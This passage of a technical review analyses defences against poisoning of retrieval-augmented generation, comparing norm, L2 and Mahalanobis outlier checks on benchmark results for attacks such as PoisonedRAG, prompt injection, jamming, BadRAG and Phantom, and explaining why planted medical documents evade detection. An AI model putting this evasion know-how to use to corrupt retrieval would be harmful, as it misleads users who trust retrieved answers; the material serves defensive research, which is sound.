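Zhang and colleagues also tested the norm check, using Contriever as the retriever and ranking texts by cosine similarity. The check examined the five texts retrieved for each question. The table gives their results on Natural Questions as percentages. Retrieval F1 measures how successfully the attacker got poisoned texts retrieved. If the attacker plants as many texts as the system retrieves, F1 equals the poisoned share of the retrieved texts. Accuracy is the share of texts that the check classified correctly, and the miss rate is the share of poisoned texts that it did not flag.

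| Attack | Success without check | Success with check | Retrieval F1 | Accuracy of check | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False answer to one question** | | | | | |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62 | 61 | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64 | 64 | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| Prompt injection, black-box | 94 | 94 | 91 | 9 | 94 |
| Prompt injection, white-box | 97 | 97 | 93 | 7 | 100 |
| AGGD | 51 | 50 | 78 | 22 | 91 |
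| CorruptRAG-AS | 89 | 90 | 86 | 14 | 90 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88 | 89 | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **Refusal to answer one question** | | | | | |
| Jamming, by instruction | 85 | 85 | 75 | 25 | 85 |
| Jamming, by oracle | 87 | 87 | 83 | 17 | 95 |
| Jamming, by optimisation | 59 | 63 | 76 | 24 | 81 |
| **Refusal whenever a phrase appears** | | | | | |
| AgentPoison | 99 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| BadRAG | 35 | 36 | 37 | 63 | 51 |
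| Phantom | 0 | 3 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The check made no real difference to any of the attacks. The small changes in success, including the increases, look like variation between runs.

The check appears to have flagged nothing. In every row, its accuracy and the retrieval F1 add up to exactly 100, as they would if it classified every clean text correctly and every poisoned text wrongly. The false-positive rate was also zero throughout. Although the last two columns seem to show that the check caught half of BadRAG's texts and all of Phantom's, miss rates below 100% probably arose because the retriever returned no poisoned texts for some questions, and those questions counted as having no misses. Phantom's miss rate of 0% would then mean that its texts never reached the check.

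The same pattern makes the check look much better on the enlarged collections. After Zhang and colleagues added five correct texts per question to Natural Questions, the check's accuracy against CorruptRAG-AS was 93%. But retrieval F1 for that attack had fallen to 7%, so a check that never flagged anything would have had the same accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues say the norm check failed because the documents come from many sources, which makes it hard to choose a reliable threshold. That may have contributed, but a simpler explanation is that documents were ranked by cosine similarity, so attackers had nothing to gain from long vectors. The choice of retriever should have favoured the check, since Zhong and colleagues and Li and colleagues found the clearest difference in length on Contriever. The benchmark is good evidence that a norm check fails under cosine similarity, but it is little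 guide to how the check would perform under the inner product, where BadRAG and Phantom were far more successful and probably relied on length.

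## In what sense does Euclidean distance assume isotropic data?

Xian and colleagues say the L2-distance check is weak because L2 distance "assumes data are isotropic". A defender can compute $\|x-\mu\|_2$ for data of any shape and set a threshold that flags 5% of clean documents, but the assumption affects how many poisoned documents the check catches. If clean embeddings follow a normal distribution, ranking documents by L2 distance from the mean is equivalent to ranking them by how improbable they are only if the clean embeddings spread equally in all directions.

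### From likelihood to distance

Suppose clean embeddings follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution in $d$ dimensions, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The likelihood of an embedding $x$ is the density $p(x)$ of this distribution at that point, and it satisfies

$$-2\log p(x)=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)+\log\det\Sigma+d\log 2\pi .$$

The last two terms are the same for every document. The first is the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the least likely documents are those with the largest Mahalanobis distance. If $\Sigma=\sigma^2 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, then $\Sigma^{-1}=I/\sigma^2$ and

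$$D(x)^2=\frac{\|x-\mu\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

When the data are isotropic, with covariance $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$, the Mahalanobis distance is the L2 distance divided by $\sigma$, so both scores rank documents identically and flag the same ones if their thresholds are set at the same quantile. For any other $\Sigma$, the two rankings differ.

The same argument works for any distribution of clean data whose density depends only on $D$ and falls as $D$ grows, including some with heavier tails than the normal distribution. It fails if clean documents form several separate clusters, because a point midway between two clusters can be close to the overall mean but have hardly any clean documents near it.

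By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most effective test at a given false-positive rate flags the places where poisoned documents are densest relative to clean ones. Defenders seldom know where poisoned documents will be dense. If they assume that density is flat, the best test flags the places where clean documents are least dense, which means accepting the smallest region that holds 95% of clean documents. In the two-dimensional example, the Mahalanobis check accepts an ellipse with an area of about 19, while the L2 check accepts a disc with an area of about 49. Both hold 95% of the clean documents, but the disc leaves an attacker 2.6 times as much room.

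The norm check needs a further assumption, that the clean data are centred on the origin. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, show that the squared length of normally distributed vectors concentrates around $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma+\|\mu\|^2$, where the trace $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the variances. If an attacker moves an embedding by a displacement $\delta$, its squared length changes on average by

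$$2\mu^\top\delta+\|\delta\|^2 .$$

The first term is negative if the displacement points back towards the origin, and it can then cancel the second term. For example, if the mean has length 20, a displacement of length 10 at about 104 degrees to the mean leaves the average squared length unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, the document beside the cloud has a squared length of 27.25, below the clean average of 29.25.

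### Validity and power

A check is valid if its false-positive rate is no higher than the defender intended, and its power is its detection rate. Anisotropic data can reduce the L2-distance check's power but do not make it invalid.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give a procedure that keeps any score valid. The defender splits the clean documents in two, fits the score on one part and holds back the other $n$ documents. A new document with score $s$ then gets the p-value

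$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of held-back documents scoring at least } s}{n+1},$$

and the defender flags it if $p\le 0.05$. If the new document is clean and comes from the same distribution as the held-back ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores. The chance that it ranks in the top 5% is therefore at most 5%. This argument uses nothing about the shape of the data or the quality of the score. A score that was simply a random number would also have a false-positive rate of 5%, and it would catch 5% of poisoned documents.

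The bounds in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) imply that 1,000 held-back documents give a rate between 4.995% and 5%, as long as no scores tie. But this is an average over all the sets the defender might have held back. For any one set of 1,000, the true rate typically differs from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points, and for a set of 100 by about 2 points. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that protect against an unlucky set but somewhat reduce the test's power.

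The number of held-back documents, $n$, also limits how strict the check can be, because no p-value can be smaller than $1/(n+1)$. A false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 held-back documents. Controlling the share of false alarms among all flags can require far more. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) describes this control as possible with any score. To find five poisoned texts among 2.7 million and keep false alarms to 10% of flags, the standard procedure would need p-values of about 0.0000002, which would require more than five million held-back clean documents.

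Xian and colleagues used the same reference set to fit the score and to set the threshold. This makes little difference for the L2 distance, which requires estimating only a mean, but it can make the Mahalanobis check unusable. Suppose a defender fits a covariance matrix to 2,000 normally distributed embeddings in 768 dimensions, without shrinkage. The squared Mahalanobis distance then averages about 768 for those 2,000 documents but about 1,250 for new clean ones, because the matrix was fitted to the first group. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the fitted documents would flag nearly every new clean document. Shrinkage, which Xian and colleagues did use, narrows this gap, but a defender still needs held-out documents to be sure of the false-positive rate.

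In Müller and Hein's experiments with image classifiers, power varied considerably while the false-positive rate stayed fixed. They scored images by Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean and set each threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images. The check missed 58% of images from outside the known classes with one classifier and 31% with another of similar accuracy. Vector lengths in the first classifier varied far more than they would under a normal distribution, while those in the second varied roughly as expected. Comparing two models can't prove that the lengths caused the difference, but detection got worse when Müller and Hein artificially shortened the vectors of the unfamiliar images and improved when they lengthened them.

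### Signal and noise in the two scores

The power that the L2-distance check loses on anisotropic data depends on how far a displacement raises the score compared with the score's ordinary variation. Suppose a poisoned document has the embedding of a random clean document moved by $\delta$, so that $x=\mu+z+\delta$, where $z$ is the clean document's own deviation from the mean. Then

$$\|x-\mu\|^2=\|z\|^2+2\delta^\top z+\|\delta\|^2 .$$

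The middle term averages zero, so the displacement adds $\|\delta\|^2$ on average, whatever its direction. The noise comes mainly from $\|z\|^2$, which for normal data has mean $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ and variance $2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2$. *A generalized spatial sign covariance matrix* (2018) derives these by writing $\|z\|^2$ as a sum of independent terms, one for each eigenvector of $\Sigma$. The same calculation on rescaled data gives the mean and variance of the squared Mahalanobis distance.

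| Squared score | Mean for clean data | Variance for clean data | Average rise from $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ | $2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2$ | $\|\delta\|^2$ |
| Mahalanobis distance | $d$ | $2d$ | $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ |

Dividing the rise by the standard deviation of the clean scores shows how visible the displacement is:

$$\text{L2: }\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\sqrt{2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2}},\qquad \text{Mahalanobis: }\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}{\sqrt{2d}} .$$

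Suppose a hypothetical embedding space has 768 dimensions, 8 with a variance of 100 and 760 with a variance of 1. Then $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma=800+760=1{,}560$ and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2=80{,}000+760=80{,}760$. The squared L2 score therefore has a mean of 1,560 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{161{,}520}\approx402$. The squared Mahalanobis score has a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1{,}536}\approx39.2$.

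If an attacker moves a document by a distance of 10, its squared L2 score rises by 100 on average. Its squared Mahalanobis score rises by 100 if the move is along a direction with a variance of 1, but by only 1 if the variance is 100. The last row of the table shows the case where the same total variance is spread evenly, at about 2.03 in every direction. The detection rates assume normally distributed data and a false-positive rate of 5%.

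| Displacement of length 10 | Rise in L2 score (standard deviations) | L2 check catches | Rise in Mahalanobis score (standard deviations) | Mahalanobis check catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along a low-variance direction | 0.25 | 7% | 2.55 | 78% |
| Along a high-variance direction | 0.25 | 9% | 0.03 | 5% |
| Any direction, variance spread evenly | 1.26 | 34% | 1.26 | 34% |

In the first row, the document has moved ten standard deviations along a direction in which clean documents hardly vary, but the L2 check flags it only slightly more often than it flags a clean document. Variation along the eight high-variance directions masks this shift. Those directions account for about half of the total variance but 99% of the variance in the L2 score, because the formula for the score's variance squares each direction's variance before adding them up.

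The second row slightly favours the L2 check. A move of 10 along a high-variance direction is one standard deviation, which is ordinary for a clean document, and it adds almost nothing to the Mahalanobis score after dividing by the variance. In this example, the two scores rise equally along a direction with a variance of about 10.

The eight wide directions also give the L2 score a long upper tail. Its skewness, calculated from the third moment given in *Concentration of a high dimensional sub-gaussian vector* (2023), is 0.99, compared with 0.10 when the variance is the same in every direction. A defender who assumed the score was normally distributed and set the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the mean would flag 6.8% of clean documents instead of 5%. Setting the threshold at a quantile of held-back scores avoids this error.

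Real data may be noisier than these formulas predict, as Müller and Hein found with image features. Suppose 768-dimensional data have a variance of 1 in every direction, but each document's deviation from the mean is multiplied by a random factor that varies by 10%. The standard deviation of the squared distance then rises from 39 to about 159, and a displacement of length 10 raises the squared distance by 0.63 standard deviations instead of 2.55. This noise affects both scores, because the covariance matrix describes the variance in each direction and can't correct for a factor that varies from document to document.

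### A case for Euclidean distance on anisotropic data

Even when variances are unequal, the L2 check is close to the best possible test for reliably detecting a displacement whatever its direction. Laurent, Loubes and Marteau (2009) showed this for normal noise with known variances in *Non asymptotic minimax rates of testing in signal detection with heterogeneous variances*. The L2 check with a quantile threshold succeeds once the displacement's squared length exceeds a constant times $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2}$, and no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

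In the 768-dimensional example, a displacement of length 20 in any direction raises the L2 score by one standard deviation. Raising the Mahalanobis score by one standard deviation takes a length of 6.3 in a low-variance direction and 63 in a high-variance one. A guarantee about length has to hold in every direction, including the high-variance ones, where the L2 check requires a displacement less than a third as long as the Mahalanobis check does.

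The Mahalanobis distance does best by a different standard, which requires that stretching, rotating or shearing the coordinates leave a test's results unchanged. Hotelling's $T^2$ test, a classical test of whether the mean of a group of observations equals a given value, uses this distance with an estimated covariance matrix. *On the Feasibility of Parsimonious Variable Selection for Hotelling's $T^2$-test* (2019) recounts that it is the most powerful test that meets this requirement. Under this standard, two displacements are equally large if they are the same number of standard deviations, whatever their Euclidean length.

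The two standards agree when clean data are isotropic. When the data are anisotropic, the L2 check is sensible for a defender who cares about straight-line length itself. Defenders often had good reason to care about it with poisoned training sets, but they have less reason to in RAG.

### The effect of dimension

As in the earlier example with 784 directions, distance checks get weaker in high dimensions even when the data are isotropic. If all 768 directions have a variance of 1, the noise formulas give the squared distance from the mean a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1{,}536}\approx39.2$. Raising the expected squared distance by one standard deviation therefore takes a displacement of about $\sqrt{39.2}\approx6.3$. To catch 95% of displaced documents at a false-positive rate of 5%, a defender needs a displacement of about 3.6 in one dimension and about 12 in 768.

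A better score cannot remove this difficulty if the defender doesn't know the direction of the displacement. *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (Kim, 2026) proves that, for fixed error rates, no test can reliably detect every displacement shorter than some constant times $d^{1/4}$ in $d$-dimensional isotropic normal noise. A test based on squared L2 distance reaches this limit, up to a constant factor. Doubling the number of dimensions therefore raises the necessary length by only 19%. Stricter error rates also raise it fairly little. In 768 dimensions, lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.1% while still catching 95% of displaced documents raises the necessary length from about 12 to about 14.

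The limit also applies to the Mahalanobis check, because rescaling each direction makes anisotropic data isotropic without reducing the number of dimensions. The other 767 directions added only noise, so the check detected just 78% of documents that had moved ten standard deviations along a single direction.

A defender who knows what kind of displacement to look for can do much better. Laurent and colleagues combine the L2 check with a second test that divides each coordinate by its standard deviation and flags a document if any result is too large. With 768 coordinates, a false-positive rate of 5% puts the second test's threshold at about four standard deviations, so it would almost never miss a displacement of ten standard deviations along one coordinate. But if the attacker spreads the same displacement evenly over the 760 low-variance coordinates, each moves by only 0.36 standard deviations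 and the second test is nearly useless. The Mahalanobis check catches 78% in both cases.

The same problem arises in robust statistics, which studies how to estimate averages from contaminated data. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) uses distance only in a first step, called "naive pruning", which removes a point if it lies much further than about $\sqrt d$ from more than a certain share of the other points. That share is twice the fraction of contaminated points. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) describes a similar rule that discards every point whose length exceeds $2\sqrt d$. In 768 dimensions that cut-off is about 55, while clean points with a variance of 1 in every direction lie about 27.7 from their mean, give or take 0.7.

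Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that a tighter cut-off does not solve the problem because it would also discard many clean points. Outliers no further out than clean points therefore stay in the data, and they can move the mean substantially if they all lie in the same direction. If they lie in random directions, they may be impossible to distinguish from clean points by any method, but their effects on the mean largely cancel.

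Diakonikolas and Kane therefore search for groups of outliers that lie in the same direction from the mean. Such a group raises the variance along that direction, which gives the covariance matrix an unusually large eigenvalue. Suppose 3% of points lie together at a distance of $\sqrt{768}$ from the clean mean. They raise the variance along their direction from 1 to about 23, which is easy to detect even though a distance check would pass them all.

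This method works for groups large enough to shift an average. Five poisoned documents in a collection of 2.7 million, placed in the same way, would add only about 0.0014 to the variance along their direction. In a sample of that size, chance raises the largest eigenvalue of clean data by about 0.03. Missing the five documents does no harm to an estimate of the mean, but one of them can be enough to change a RAG system's answer.

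## How far from isotropic are real text embeddings?

The more unequal the variances of clean embeddings, the more a defender loses by using Euclidean distance. Published measurements show that current retrievers produce clearly anisotropic embeddings, though most are much closer to isotropic than the vectors inside ordinary language models. The figures are easy to misread because researchers use "anisotropic" to mean either that the mean is far from the origin or that variances differ between directions.

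### What the average cosine measures

The most common measure of isotropy is the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen pairs of texts. An average near 1 means the embeddings point in roughly the same direction, a pattern researchers call a narrow cone. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) object in *IsoScore* that this average depends heavily on the mean. Isotropy is a property of the covariance matrix, so adding the same vector to every embedding should not change the measure.

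The long, thin cloud from the two-dimensional example illustrates the problem. It is centred at (4, 3), with a variance of 4 along its length and 0.25 across it. The table compares it with a round cloud that has the same centre and a variance of 0.25 in every direction, assuming both are normally distributed.

| Cloud | Average cosine | Average cosine after centring | Variances after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
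| Round | 0.99 | 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Long and thin | 0.96 | 0 | 4 and 0.25 |

The round cloud is slightly more anisotropic than the thin one when measured by average cosine. Centring (subtracting the mean from every embedding) brings both averages to 0, but the thin cloud is still four times as long as it is wide.

If embeddings vary in length, a shifted mean on its own harms only the norm check, because the L2-distance check subtracts the mean anyway.

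### Counting effective dimensions

The eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ of the covariance matrix show the unequal variances directly. The participation ratio condenses them into one number:

$$PR=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2}.$$

The ratio equals $d$ for isotropic data and 1 for data on a straight line, so it works as an effective number of dimensions. The thin cloud has 1.12 effective dimensions out of 2, and the hypothetical 768-dimensional space with eight high-variance directions has about 30. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) centres embeddings before computing the ratio, because otherwise the direction of the mean dominates the result.

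Rudman and colleagues' own measure, IsoScore, runs from 0 to 1. It scales the list of eigenvalues to a standard length and measures how far the result lies from a list of ones. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, simplify the formula for a later version of the score. The same algebra works for the original:

$$\text{IsoScore}=\frac{PR-1}{d-1}.$$

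IsoScore is therefore the participation ratio on a different scale. As Bernas and colleagues point out, it measures how unequal the variances are but not which directions have the large ones.

Both measures are also insensitive to small variances, because squaring the eigenvalues gives the large ones most of the weight. Suppose half of the 760 low-variance directions in the hypothetical space had a variance of 0.1 instead of 1, and the other half had 1.9. The participation ratio would barely change, from 30.1 to 29.9. But a displacement of length 10 along a direction with a variance of 0.1 would raise the squared Mahalanobis distance by 1,000 instead of 100. Effective rank, a similar measure based on entropy, gives small eigenvalues more weight and would fall from 147 to 116. A defender can tell from a low participation ratio that the L2 score is noisy, but not how much they would gain from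 using the Mahalanobis distance.

### From word vectors to language models

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) traces the early research. Mu and Viswanath (2018), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that a few directions dominated embeddings of single words, and removed those directions. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, reported that embeddings from BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, lay in narrow cones. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that a handful of "rogue" coordinates could dominate cosine similarity, and corrected for this by standardising, which rescales every coordinate to the same variance.

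Rudman and colleagues' criticism applies to the evidence for narrow cones. The coordinates of GPT-2's mean vector range from about −32 to 198, which would produce high cosines whatever the variances. But GPT-2 is anisotropic in both senses. Parupudi measured an average cosine of 0.996 and found that a single coordinate held 41% of the variance. The participation ratio was about 2 out of a possible 768.

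Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found that the space contains clusters that are closer to isotropic than the whole. The research institute AIRI describes a 2024 conference paper with similar results for encoders, the type of language model that includes BERT. Their internal representations stayed locally isotropic almost throughout training. Some of a collection's anisotropy may therefore come from the distances between topics. A single covariance matrix for the whole collection can't separate those distances from the spread within each topic.

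### Current embedding models

Parupudi measured 19 models on pairs of short sentences. The table shows nine of them, with effective dimensions calculated from the published participation ratios.

| Model | Coordinates | Average cosine | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Language models without embedding training** | | | |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.996 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.466 | 16 |
| BERT-base | 768 | 0.549 | 50 |
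| **Models trained to produce embeddings** | | | |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.406 | 33 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 4,096 | 0.415 | 115 |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 0.696 | 122 |
| BGE-large | 1,024 | 0.308 | 128 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 384 | 0.018 | 142 |
| all-mpnet-base | 768 | 0.016 | 170 |

E5-large and BGE-large show the difference between the two kinds of anisotropy. Their effective dimensions are nearly equal, but E5-large's average cosine is more than twice BGE-large's. A defender who looked only at cosines would wrongly conclude that E5-large's variances were much more unequal.

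Nine of the ten embedding models in Parupudi's full list have about 115 to 170 effective dimensions, although their vectors have 384 to 4,096 coordinates. Larger models tend to have lower IsoScores partly because the formula divides by the number of coordinates.

These figures also depend on the text and on any instruction given to the model. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, embedded 10,000 Wikipedia texts under different instructions. Their IsoScores for E5-Mistral correspond to about 137 effective dimensions when the texts are embedded as passages to retrieve, 313 as search queries, and 24 for classification. The figure for Parupudi's sentences was 33. A defender should therefore measure the shape of the embeddings on the protected collection, using the retriever's own instruction.

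Tsukagoshi and Sasano also estimated dimension locally, from each text's distances to its two nearest neighbours. For E5-Mistral passages, this gave about 37 dimensions instead of 137. The gap suggests that the embeddings form a curved or clustered cloud, which neither a sphere nor an ellipsoid describes well.

### What training and whitening change

Most current retrievers learn by contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes others apart. Tsukagoshi and Sasano compared BERT-large with a contrastively trained version of it and found that the IsoScore rose from 0.019 to 0.161, or from about 20 to 166 effective dimensions out of 1,024. Averaging BERT's word vectors, instead of using its single summary vector, gives about 100 effective dimensions without contrastive training. Contrastive training also doesn't guarantee an even spread, since Parupudi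 counts the contrastively trained E5-Mistral among the anisotropic models.

A defender can also change the embeddings after the model produces them. *Investigating Distributions of Telecom Adapted Sentence Embeddings for Document Retrieval* (2024) lists three such changes: centring combined with removal of the top directions, standardising, and whitening. Centring alone does not change any variance. Standardising equalises the variances of the coordinates but leaves correlations between them, so it would raise the thin cloud's effective dimensions only from 1.12 to 1.13, because that cloud runs diagonally across both coordinates.

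Whitening removes the correlations as well, by replacing each embedding $x$ with

$$z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu).$$

After whitening, the covariance matrix of the reference embeddings is the identity, so their IsoScore is exactly 1. The L2 norm of a whitened embedding, $\|z\|_2$, equals the Mahalanobis distance of the original embedding $x$, so an L2 check on whitened embeddings is a Mahalanobis check on the originals. Whitening does not separate clusters or make the data normally distributed.

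Removing the highest-variance directions is a cruder remedy. In the hypothetical 768-dimensional space, removing all eight would leave isotropic data. The L2 check would then detect about 78% of documents displaced by 10 along a low-variance direction, as the Mahalanobis check does, but it could no longer detect any displacement along the removed directions.

Defenders can apply these changes to a copy of the embeddings used only for the check, so that retrieval stays the same. If they centre the documents in the searched collection itself, inner-product rankings stay the same, because every document's score for a given query shifts by the same amount, but cosine-similarity rankings can change.

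### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers, and is it harmful?

Nearly all current text-embedding models are transformers, neural networks built around self-attention, in which each word's representation draws on those of the other words. One early explanation for anisotropy was that training repeatedly pushes the representations of rare words in a common direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested this explanation in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, using models that read characters or bytes instead of words. These models also had high average cosines in at least one layer, as did most of the speech and image transformers the researchers tried. Most older-style image networks without self-attention did not. They also found that an untrained transformer layer slightly raised the average cosine of its inputs. They suggest that training shifts representations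 in a shared direction because this lets self-attention focus more sharply on particular words.

Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, identify the large Pythia models as isotropic counterexamples and trace their isotropy to the last normalisation step. In Parupudi's table, the transformer all-MiniLM-L6 has an average cosine of 0.018, which also counts against a strict reading of "inherent". Godey and colleagues' evidence supports the weaker claim that transformers tend to acquire a shifted mean unless something in their training or design prevents it. Because they measured cosines, their results provide little evidence about unequal variances.

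The evidence on whether anisotropy does harm is also mixed. Parupudi removed the ten highest-variance directions from each model and checked how well cosine similarity agreed with the labels in seven datasets. In the nine most anisotropic models, the average rank correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.42. In the other ten, it fell by 0.014. Removing ten random directions from the anisotropic models made little difference. The dominant directions seem to be mostly noise in the most anisotropic models and to carry some meaning in the others.

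Other results give no general reason to prefer isotropic embeddings. Rudman and Eickhoff found that more isotropic BERT models performed worse on several tasks, according to *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024). In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) trained a small retriever to spread its embeddings over more directions. The average cosine similarity fell from 0.80 to 0.14 on a set of financial questions, and retrieval quality did not change. Developers who care only about search results therefore have little reason to make their embeddings isotropic.

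### Are anisotropic retrievers easier to poison?

Ben-Tov and Sharif's GASLITE attack succeeded more often against E5 than against MiniLM, although both retrievers use cosine similarity. Random texts had much higher cosine similarity with each other in E5. They therefore hypothesise that anisotropic spaces are easier to attack, since an attacker needs more passages to cover widely spread queries. They left a causal test to future work.

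The average cosine is a sensible measure for this argument because it can be used to estimate how closely one passage can match many queries. A passage that points along the mean query $\bar q$ has an average cosine of $\|\bar q\|$ with unit-length queries, and for a large set of queries $\|\bar q\|$ is roughly the square root of the average cosine between them. With Parupudi's figures, $\|\bar q\|$ would be 0.83 for E5-large and 0.13 for all-MiniLM-L6. But clean documents also score higher in a narrow cone, so a high cosine does not guarantee that a planted passage will outrank them.

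Li and colleagues tested the relationship across seven retrievers, with the average cosine and IsoScore as separate predictors. On MS MARCO, poisoning was more successful against retrievers with a higher average cosine (correlation 0.91), but the relationship was not significant on the other two collections. Even the MS MARCO result depends on few models, because four of the seven retrievers had attack success rates below 1% with 50 planted documents. IsoScore had no significant correlation with poisoning success on any collection, and the direction was the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, with more successful attacks where variances were more even.

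If these results link vulnerability to anything, they link it to a shifted mean, not to unequal variances. Li and colleagues could have used their retrained model to test for causation, but they re-tested it only on reworded and misspelled queries, and it was no more robust to those than before.

### What the measured shapes mean for a spherical threshold

For embeddings that vary in length, the noise formulas for the L2 score translate effective dimensions into lost power. The squared L2 distance has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/PR}$ if the data are normal. Compared with isotropic data of the same total variance, the displacement needed to raise the score by one standard deviation is longer by a factor of

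$$\left(\frac{d}{PR}\right)^{1/4}.$$

With Parupudi's figures, this factor is 1.3 for all-MiniLM-L6, 1.7 for E5-large and 3.3 for E5-Mistral. Unequal variances therefore make the L2 check moderately less sensitive on most current retrievers and much less sensitive on a few.

If a retriever scales its embeddings to length 1, a document's distance from the mean depends only on its angle to the mean, so a spherical threshold accepts every document inside a circular cone around the mean direction. The average cosine between pairs of embeddings matters in this case because it equals the squared length of the mean.

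| Model, with embeddings scaled to length 1 | Typical distance of a clean document from the mean | Distance of a document at right angles to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| E5-large | 0.55 | 1.30 |

On all-MiniLM-L6, almost every possible document is about equally far from the mean, so distance does little to distinguish poisoned documents from clean ones. On E5-large, the check can easily flag a document outside the cone. But a poisoned document has to lie near the queries it targets, and those queries usually point in roughly the same direction as the others. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) found that the centroids of single-topic queries had cosine similarities of 0.47 to 0.96 with the global centroid, depending on the model. Inside the cone, the check allows the same distance from the mean in every direction, although E5-large effectively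 uses only about 120 of its 1,024 dimensions.

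## What happened when norm and covariance-based checks met the same poisoned medical documents?

Xian and colleagues planted documents in medical collections and compared the norm check with a check based on the Mahalanobis distance. On MedCPT and SPECTER, two retrievers trained on scientific text, the norm check caught fewer than half of the planted documents, while the Mahalanobis check caught more than 98%. On Contriever, both caught more than 95%. This is good evidence against relying on the norm. It is weaker evidence against the L2 distance, the subject of the remark about isotropic data, because Xian and colleagues report no detection rates for it.

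Xian and colleagues first posted the study in 2024 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

### 225 combinations

Xian and colleagues took their collections, questions and retrievers from *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which had assembled them to measure how much RAG helps language models with medical questions. They used three of the collections: about 126,000 passages from 18 textbooks, 301,000 passages from the clinical reference work StatPearls, and a random two million of the 23.9 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The 7,663 questions form five sets, three from medical examinations and two from research literature.

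Contriever is a general-purpose retriever, and SPECTER learned from citations between scientific papers. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained the third retriever, MedCPT, on 255 million pairs of PubMed searches and the articles users clicked.

The planted documents contained five kinds of text: invented personal details, invented diagnoses, and false passages written for three general question-answering datasets. The tests covered 225 combinations of three collections, three retrievers, five question sets and five kinds of text. Each planted document targeted one question, and the attack succeeded if the document ranked in the top two results for that question. This standard is strict, because Xiong and colleagues' system passes 32 passages to the language model by default. But it measures only retrieval, not whether the language model would have relied on the document.

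Success rates ranged from 58% to 100% and averaged 84%. The table shows averages over the three collections and five kinds of text.

| Question set | Average question length (tokens) | MedCPT (%) | SPECTER (%) | Contriever (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 177 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| MMLU-Med | 63 | 76 | 86 | 82 |
| MedMCQA | 26 | 75 | 81 | 64 |
| PubMedQA | 24 | 94 | 90 | 79 |
| BioASQ | 17 | 90 | 92 | 60 |

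Xian and colleagues suggest that PubMedQA's high rates come from its long questions, whose meaning the added text hardly changes, but by their own figures PubMedQA's questions are among the shortest. The explanation fits MedQA much better. It doesn't explain BioASQ's results, since BioASQ has the shortest questions and still reaches 90% on two retrievers.

The attacker doesn't need to know the exact wording of a question. When Xian and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions from three of the sets, the attack's average success rate on the textbook collection fell only from 91% to 85%.

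The 225 combinations may not all be independent evidence. For MedCPT and Contriever, 42 of the 50 success rates published for StatPearls match those for PubMed to two decimal places. This is surprising because the two collections contain different texts, and one is nearly seven times as large as the other. A copying error is one possible explanation.

### Why the planted documents match their questions

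Xian and colleagues explain the attack's success with a property they call orthogonal augmentation. Think of a planted document as a question with other text added to it. The added text moves the embedding away from the question's embedding $q$ by some shift $v$, so the document lands at $x=q+v$. They found that this shift is roughly perpendicular to $q$, which makes $q^\top v$ close to zero. The inner product between the question and the document is then

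$$q^\top x=\|q\|^2+q^\top v\approx\|q\|^2 ,$$

which is about as high as if nothing had been added.

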